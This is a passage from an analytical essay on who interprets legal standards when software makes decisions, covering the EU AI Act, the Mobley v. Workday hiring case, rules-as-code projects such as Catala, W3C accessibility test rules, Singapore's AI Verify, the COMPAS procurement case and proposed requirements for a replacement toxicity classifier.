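Sharma and Molamohammadi go too far in arguing that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. The employer in the table could calculate the 0.67 without seeing any code, using its own list of applicants and interviews, provided it knew the applicants' groups. Finding out which component to change is harder. The study is a review of research and law, so it does not show how often this happens. Sharma and Molamohammadi also acknowledge that nobody has tested their proposed remedies.

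### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act makes one company, the provider, responsible for the system as a product. For a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, write the technical documentation and instructions, and assess whether the system conforms to the Act. If the provider buys components, it needs a written agreement that gives it the information and technical access to do this, although most free and open-source components are exempt. This fills part of the gap in Sharma and Molamohammadi's example.

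The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

This division leaves most of the interpretation to the provider. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" training data. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that this could mean data that resembles the general population, workers in the occupation, all applicants, or only qualified applicants. An employer that follows the provider's instructions adopts whichever meaning the provider chose.

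A deployer legally becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer that bought a chatbot for drafting emails and used it to rank CVs could therefore take on all the provider's duties, probably without the documents needed to fulfil them.

Breaking these rules can lead to fines, but the Act does not give a rejected applicant a right to compensation. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination alone. An applicant would have to rely mainly on equality and data protection law, and would normally bring an equality claim against the employer.

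### When employers' own practices become the test

A court has to decide what counts as compliance, whoever the defendant is. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that US courts had often taken their answer from employers. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

The process starts with a vague statute such as Title VII. Personnel managers and lawyers respond by creating anti-discrimination policies, training and grievance procedures. Employers copy one another until these practices look like what any law-abiding company would do. Lawyers then cite them in court. Judges first mention them, later treat them as relevant, and finally defer to them, inferring from their mere existence that the employer did not discriminate.

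In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense to some claims of harassment by a supervisor. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. A grievance procedure can help to prove both.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when judges had to rule on something about the employer they could not observe directly. A rejected applicant's claim about a large vendor's algorithm could easily meet both conditions.

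These results call for caution. Most disputes end without a written opinion, so some of the increase could reflect changes in which cases settled. Deference can also be sensible if a practice works. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), a study of 708 US workplaces, found that making particular people responsible for diversity was followed by the broadest gains for women and Black people in management, while diversity training did little. A judge who gave credit for the first but not the second would be relying on evidence rather than appearances. Courts also do not always defer, and have ruled against taxpayers who blamed their software.

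If most vendors published bias audits, a judge might come to treat an audit as evidence that a company was careful, without asking whether the auditor had used invented applicants. This has not happened in *Mobley*. Workday has said publicly that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but Judge Lin's 2024 and 2025 rulings rest on the statutes, earlier cases and the plaintiffs' allegations.

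### What can a rejected applicant find out?

In the United States, an applicant may never learn that software scored her. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* needed a lawsuit to find out which employers had switched on Workday's AI features, and Workday can look up an individual's score only with the employer's consent or under a court order.

Europeans have stronger rights. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much to disclose. The AI Act also gives people a right to have the deployer explain the role a high-risk system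 played in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

An applicant might learn from such an explanation that a gap in her employment history lowered her score. She probably wouldn't learn that the vendor had tested the tool for bias only on qualified applicants, because that decision concerned whole groups and is not part of her file. She would need the vendor's test report, but Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that even employers often receive only a summary. They also warn that vendors may not keep old versions of a model and employers may not record their cut-offs. By the time she complains, it may be impossible to establish which version of the tool rejected her.

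## Should vendors hold this power, and what could check it?

An applicant who can't find out how a vendor tested its tool has good reason to complain about secrecy. It doesn't follow that someone else should have chosen the test. The case for letting vendors interpret standards rests on four claims:

1. Someone has to choose a definition and a threshold before the software can run, and courts and regulators may take years.
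2. Vendors know their own systems better than anyone else does.
3. A tool that many organisations share treats similar cases alike, which hundreds of separate recruiters or officials would not.
4. Customers who dislike a vendor's choices can change the settings or switch to a competitor.

If all this is true, a vendor's reading is an acceptable working answer until a court or regulator supplies a better one.

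The AI Act's late standards show that someone has to make a choice, but that doesn't give the vendor a right to make it. In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022) argues that companies writing software make rules for other people's behaviour without the public procedures that constrain a legislature, and that they should not release code that fails minimum standards of legitimacy. A vendor could reply that private parties interpret the law all the time, since every employer has to decide what Title VII requires before a court rules. But an employer decides for its own workplace and answers for the result, while a vendor decides for hundreds of employers and its contracts usually leave them with most of the cost if it is wrong.

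Vendors also have real technical knowledge, but knowing how a model produces its scores doesn't tell an engineer which comparison between men and women is fair. A vendor benefits from a definition that its own product passes. IAB Europe's reading of data protection law, for example, would have spared it a controller's duties. Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too, and the Internal Revenue Service publishes simplified answers that it doesn't have to honour. The people who define a test should therefore be independent of those whose product has to pass it, but they don't have to work for the government.

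Treating similar cases alike is a benefit only if the shared rule is right. Suppose that each of five employers wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all five has about a 1 in 400 chance of being rejected by all of them. If they all use the same tool and it scores her the same way each time, that chance is 30%. The employers make no more mistakes on average, but they all fall on the same people. A shared tool is easier to correct, because one change fixes it for everyone, but somebody has to find the error and act on it. Colorado's programmers took almost two years to fix a benefits rule after a newspaper reported on the harm.

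### How often do people change a default?

Customers can reject a vendor's choices only if they know about them and have the time and skill to change them. Diver adds that people tend to assume the designer knows best. He cites Shah and Sandvig's 2008 study of home wireless routers, which found that only about half the owners of the most popular brand had changed any default, although manuals and the press had urged them to. When the manufacturer had already chosen the setting experts recommended, 96% to 99% of owners kept it, but only 28% to 57% made the recommended change when it was left to them.

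Companies can employ specialists, so they may change defaults more often than households do, but there is little evidence about how companies treat defaults. In the Workday lawsuit, far more employers had left one of the disputed features off than had switched it on, but that doesn't show how many had considered it. Vendors also have a reason to offer few options. Diver points out that flexible software costs more to write, maintain and support.

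Even a customer who studies every setting may not choose what the affected person would want. An employer can switch suppliers if its screening tool rejects too many good candidates, but the candidates can't choose which software scores them, and the employer may be happy with a tool that treats some of them unfairly.

### Does code freeze the law?

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, thinks the problem is more basic than who makes the choice. The legislature enacts a written statute, agencies apply it and courts interpret it, but writing a program does all three in one step. Hildebrandt calls this "freezing the future", because the program keeps applying its author's reading of the rule after circumstances have changed.

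Suppose benefits software defines a household as people who sleep at the same address for most of the month, and a flood forces a family to split among three relatives' homes. A judge could consider the rule's purpose and treat them as one household, but the software records three. Its developers could add an exception for floods, but they can't list every event that might separate a family. Hildebrandt concludes that such design choices belong to "the people" and the courts, not to software developers.

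One reply is that officials and written guidance can be rigid too, and that a programmer can change a line of code faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Another is that software that encodes law need not decide anyone's case. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* discusses Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter who defends "rules as code", the practice of writing legal rules in a form that computers can process. Waddington distinguishes a program that shows what an Act says from one that tells people what their rights are. The first could help someone follow a long list of conditions and exceptions without settling what they mean, much as a published statute usually comes without the court decisions that interpret it.

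Diver accepts that such a program could help people if its design makes its limits clear, but he thinks no program should have legal effect. He notes that people misread the law all the time, but a misreading built into software is harder for the affected person to question. His example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the benefit's computer system departed from the legislation in places and left staff little room for workarounds, such as accepting some claims early when fairness required it. The charity thought better design could have avoided some of these problems.

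Hildebrandt's argument fits fixed rules and thresholds better than it fits a language model that applies a written policy. A model might well treat the flooded family as still one household, but its answer might change after an update, and another model might give a different one. The family could therefore face unpredictable decisions instead of rigid ones.

In either case they would need the protections Hildebrandt considers a minimum: a right to appeal, an explanation of how the system reached its result, a legal justification for the decision, and access to an independent court. She stresses that explaining a decision does not justify it. "Your score fell because of a gap in your employment" explains a rejection, but the employer would still have to show that the law allows it to count the gap. These protections cost money, and Hildebrandt expects that a surge of legal challenges could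 tempt governments to restrict appeals.

### Shared test rules for web accessibility

Some disagreements are narrow enough for vendors to settle together in public. *W3C Publishes WCAG Testers Consistency List* (Fiers, 2022) explains that two accessibility checkers can give very different results for the same page, partly because they handle unusual cases differently. For example, if an image has no text description but the page's code hides it from screen readers, one checker might report a missing description, while another ignores the image because no screen reader will announce it.

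The World Wide Web Consortium's Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) rules spell out how to handle such cases. According to hidde.blog, makers of testing tools and other interested people write the rules by agreement, and the group responsible for the WCAG accessibility guidelines reviews the ones that apply to WCAG. The consortium also publishes a list showing how consistently different tools and auditors follow the rules, so customers can check a vendor's results against rules the vendor did not write alone. CADE's *World Wide Web Consortium publishes accessibility testing rules* adds that the rules' common, readable format lets people who don't program dispute them.

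Shared ACT rules move authority from each vendor to a group in which vendors have a large part, under W3C's review. The main drawback is the labour involved. hidde.blog calls the work tedious, and W3C has to keep updating the rules. The rules are also optional. W3C's *Understanding Test Rules for WCAG Success Criteria* states that a website conforms by meeting the WCAG criteria, not by passing the ACT rules. A mistake in a test rule therefore can't change the standard, but a vendor can also ignore the rules.

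Agreed rules don't enable a checker to tell that "brown bread" is the wrong description for a steak, or make a shop fix its website. But similar rules could help with bias audits. Auditors could probably agree on how to round an impact ratio, which group's rate to divide by, and when a group is too small to count. They would find it much harder to agree on whether to compare all applicants or only qualified ones, because that depends on what they think discrimination is.

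### Law written as code

France's Catala project involves lawyers in the programming, using a language that places the code for each rule beside the legal text it implements. Its designers found that the specifications French government lawyers wrote for programmers were often ambiguous, and programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers to clarify them. The designers propose that a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together instead.

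Suppose a statute provides a supplement for each child "living at home", and a child spends alternate weeks with each parent. The programmer can't finish the calculation without knowing whether each parent gets the full supplement, half of it or nothing. The lawyer chooses a reading, and anyone who later opens the file can find that reading next to the statute's wording.

Research on French housing benefit suggests that this would expose many choices. For *Rules, Computation and Politics*, researchers who couldn't get the official source code rebuilt the calculation themselves and met the ministry officials who write the housing rules. The paper identifies three kinds of choice that developers make unnoticed: they can be imprecise, simplify a rule, or make part of it invisible. It also reports that errors in published legal texts were a normal part of the work, and that nobody had an overview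 of a whole area of law.

Catala is still mainly a research project, and its code is not an official version of French law. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) names leaders from two universities and Inria, a public research institute. France's tax authority has gone further with a related tool, Mlang. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the authority was moving its income tax system to Mlang. Researchers had built the tool by reverse-engineering the existing system and had checked it against the authority's private tests. This is evidence that a government will adopt open-source legal software, but not that its lawyers and programmers now write the rules together. Diver describes another system in regular use, RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which the Netherlands' tax authority writes rules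 that computers can run.

These projects let government lawyers make decisions that programmers or vendors might otherwise make. The lawyers have a better claim to make them, but an agency that writes the official code interprets the law it also enforces. If a court rejects its reading, a programmer in the agency will probably have to interpret the judgment to update the code.

The work takes experts' time and never ends, because legislation and case law keep changing. There may also be a political downside if governments start to prefer rules that are easy to program. Denmark already encourages simple rules and unambiguous terms in legislation, partly to reduce the need for officials' discretion. Careful coding can't settle what "undue hardship" means or supply a bias metric that the legislature never chose.

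### Singapore's public test toolkit

A government can also publish a test without putting its result into law. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022 and released the code to the public in 2023. AI Verify combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist of a company's procedures, organised under 11 principles. A company runs the tests on its own system and can show the report to customers.

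The toolkit gives a public agency more influence over what companies examine and how. The agency shares this influence with a foundation it set up to develop AI Verify. The foundation's leading members at the launch included Google, IBM and Microsoft. Companies can use the software for free, but they have to provide the staff and data, and someone has to pay for maintenance.

AI Verify sets no ethical standard and does not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. A company that uses it still has to choose suitable test data, select a fairness metric, and decide what result is good enough. The 2022 version relied on existing open-source tools, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, so it inherited some of their developers' choices. More than 50 companies showed interest in the pilot, which suggests that businesses want a recognised test but does not show that the test makes their systems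 fairer.

### Treating a purchase as a policy decision

Public bodies can take back some of the vendor's authority when they buy software. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) begins with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after considering his COMPAS score, which estimates the risk of reoffending. Wisconsin said it gave men and women the same assessment, then compared each person with a "norming" group of the same sex.

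Suppose a man and a woman get the same raw score, higher than the scores of 50% of men and 80% of women. The woman appears riskier if the state compares each of them with their own sex, but they appear equally risky if it compares both with the same group. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about this choice, and conclude that it left the decision to the vendor.

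The courts couldn't establish how COMPAS used gender either, because the vendor kept its method secret, and this made the vendor's choice harder to challenge. In 2017 the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question". But he argued that Loomis's case was unsuitable because it was unclear what COMPAS did, and the Court declined to hear it.

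Many agencies know little about the software they use. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states, and only one jurisdiction provided both the algorithm and details of how it was developed. Mulligan and Bamberger attribute this lack of knowledge partly to procurement law, which focuses on price, competition and fair bidding. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract, so the people the software will score have no say.

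Mulligan and Bamberger propose that an agency treat a software purchase as policymaking when the software's design limits the agency's future discretion or settles a question of values. The agency would take expert advice, involve the public and give reasons that a court could review. Under this approach, Wisconsin would have had to explain why it compared women only with women. They also recommend "contestable design", meaning software that reveals the value choices built into it and prompts officials to reconsider them.

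This would give more authority to officials, the public and reviewing courts, but it would slow purchases and require technical knowledge that many agencies lack. Mulligan and Bamberger pointed to the US Digital Service and 18F, two teams of technologists in the federal government, as models for a central source of expertise. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service and closed 18F.

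Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* warns that local governments may acquire AI without a conventional call for bids. For instance, a city might receive an AI feature in an update to software it already owns and never consider how the feature interprets the law. Court review may not catch the problem either. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, points out that judges rely on the record of a decision, and that the software officials must use influences what goes into that record. If the software doesn't prompt officials for a relevant fact, the judge may not learn that it was missing.

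None of this affects private purchases. An employer can buy a hiring tool without asking for public comment or explaining its choice of metric.

### Ten requirements for a measurement tool

The planned closure of Perspective will leave researchers unable to check old results. It prompted Hartmann and colleagues to set out ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five concerning governance.

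| Requirement | What the tool or its operator should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and keep versions that others can cite |
| Validity | State which construct the tool measures, and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, or report that this information is missing |
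| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Test each language separately and publish the results |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any vendor's control, and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders examine the model, its training data and the labelling rules |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities it affects, and preserve their disagreements |
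| Accountability | Have independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish their findings and the changes made in response |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that the tool survives if one funder leaves |

Seven of these requirements apply to any measurement tool. For example, a bias checker that compared only qualified applicants would have to make that clear to employers to meet the validity requirement. Contextuality is specific to abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people disagree about the construct being measured.

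Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that met both the reproducibility and validity requirements. Guard models let customers define harm themselves in a prompt, but customers then have to record each version of that prompt. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

The requirements would give researchers, auditors and affected communities more authority, but they would still leave a decision to the user. Suppose six out of ten people consider a comment toxic. A tool that met the uncertainty requirement might preserve that disagreement by giving the comment a score of 0.6. This would be more informative than Perspective's score, but a forum would still have to decide whose view should prevail and whether to remove the comment.

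Some of the requirements also create privacy risks. A tool that uses information about the speaker, the target and their earlier conversation needs more personal data, often about people who already face abuse. Publishing information about the labellers could also expose them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They do not estimate what their proposal would cost, but they point out that research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance, and that a toxicity classifier needs repeated testing because language changes. They also accept that the requirements mainly reflect researchers' priorities.

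### Who would maintain a shared tool?

Hartmann and colleagues suggest MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate list of hazards, as a model for independence, accountability and sustainability. Its safety working group includes people from industry, academia and civil society. In 2022 MLCommons also took over Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began inside Meta. If Google had transferred Perspective to a similar organization, researchers might still be able to use it next year.

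MLCommons is not fully independent of vendors. It is a business association under US tax law, and its members include companies whose models its benchmarks can test. Competing companies may stop one another from writing a definition that favours a single product, but they could all prefer an easy test. The consortium's members and staff gain authority over the shared list of categories, but developers who adopt it can still merge categories and set their own thresholds.

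ROOST, the non-profit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, shares software more than definitions. It began in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, from funders that included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. A small forum can use ROOST's tools to apply its own policy, which gives it more authority, but it must also write and test that policy, and ROOST's maintainers still decide which features to build. Having several funders protects ROOST if one leaves, but four years is less than half the time Google has supported Perspective.

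Hartmann and colleagues want three scholarly associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with a defined source of funding to oversee model versions, labelling rules and archives. The group would be more independent of vendors than MLCommons, but it would have no public mandate to decide what people may write under a newspaper article. It could publish a well-documented measure of toxicity, and the newspaper's editors would still have to decide which comments to remove.
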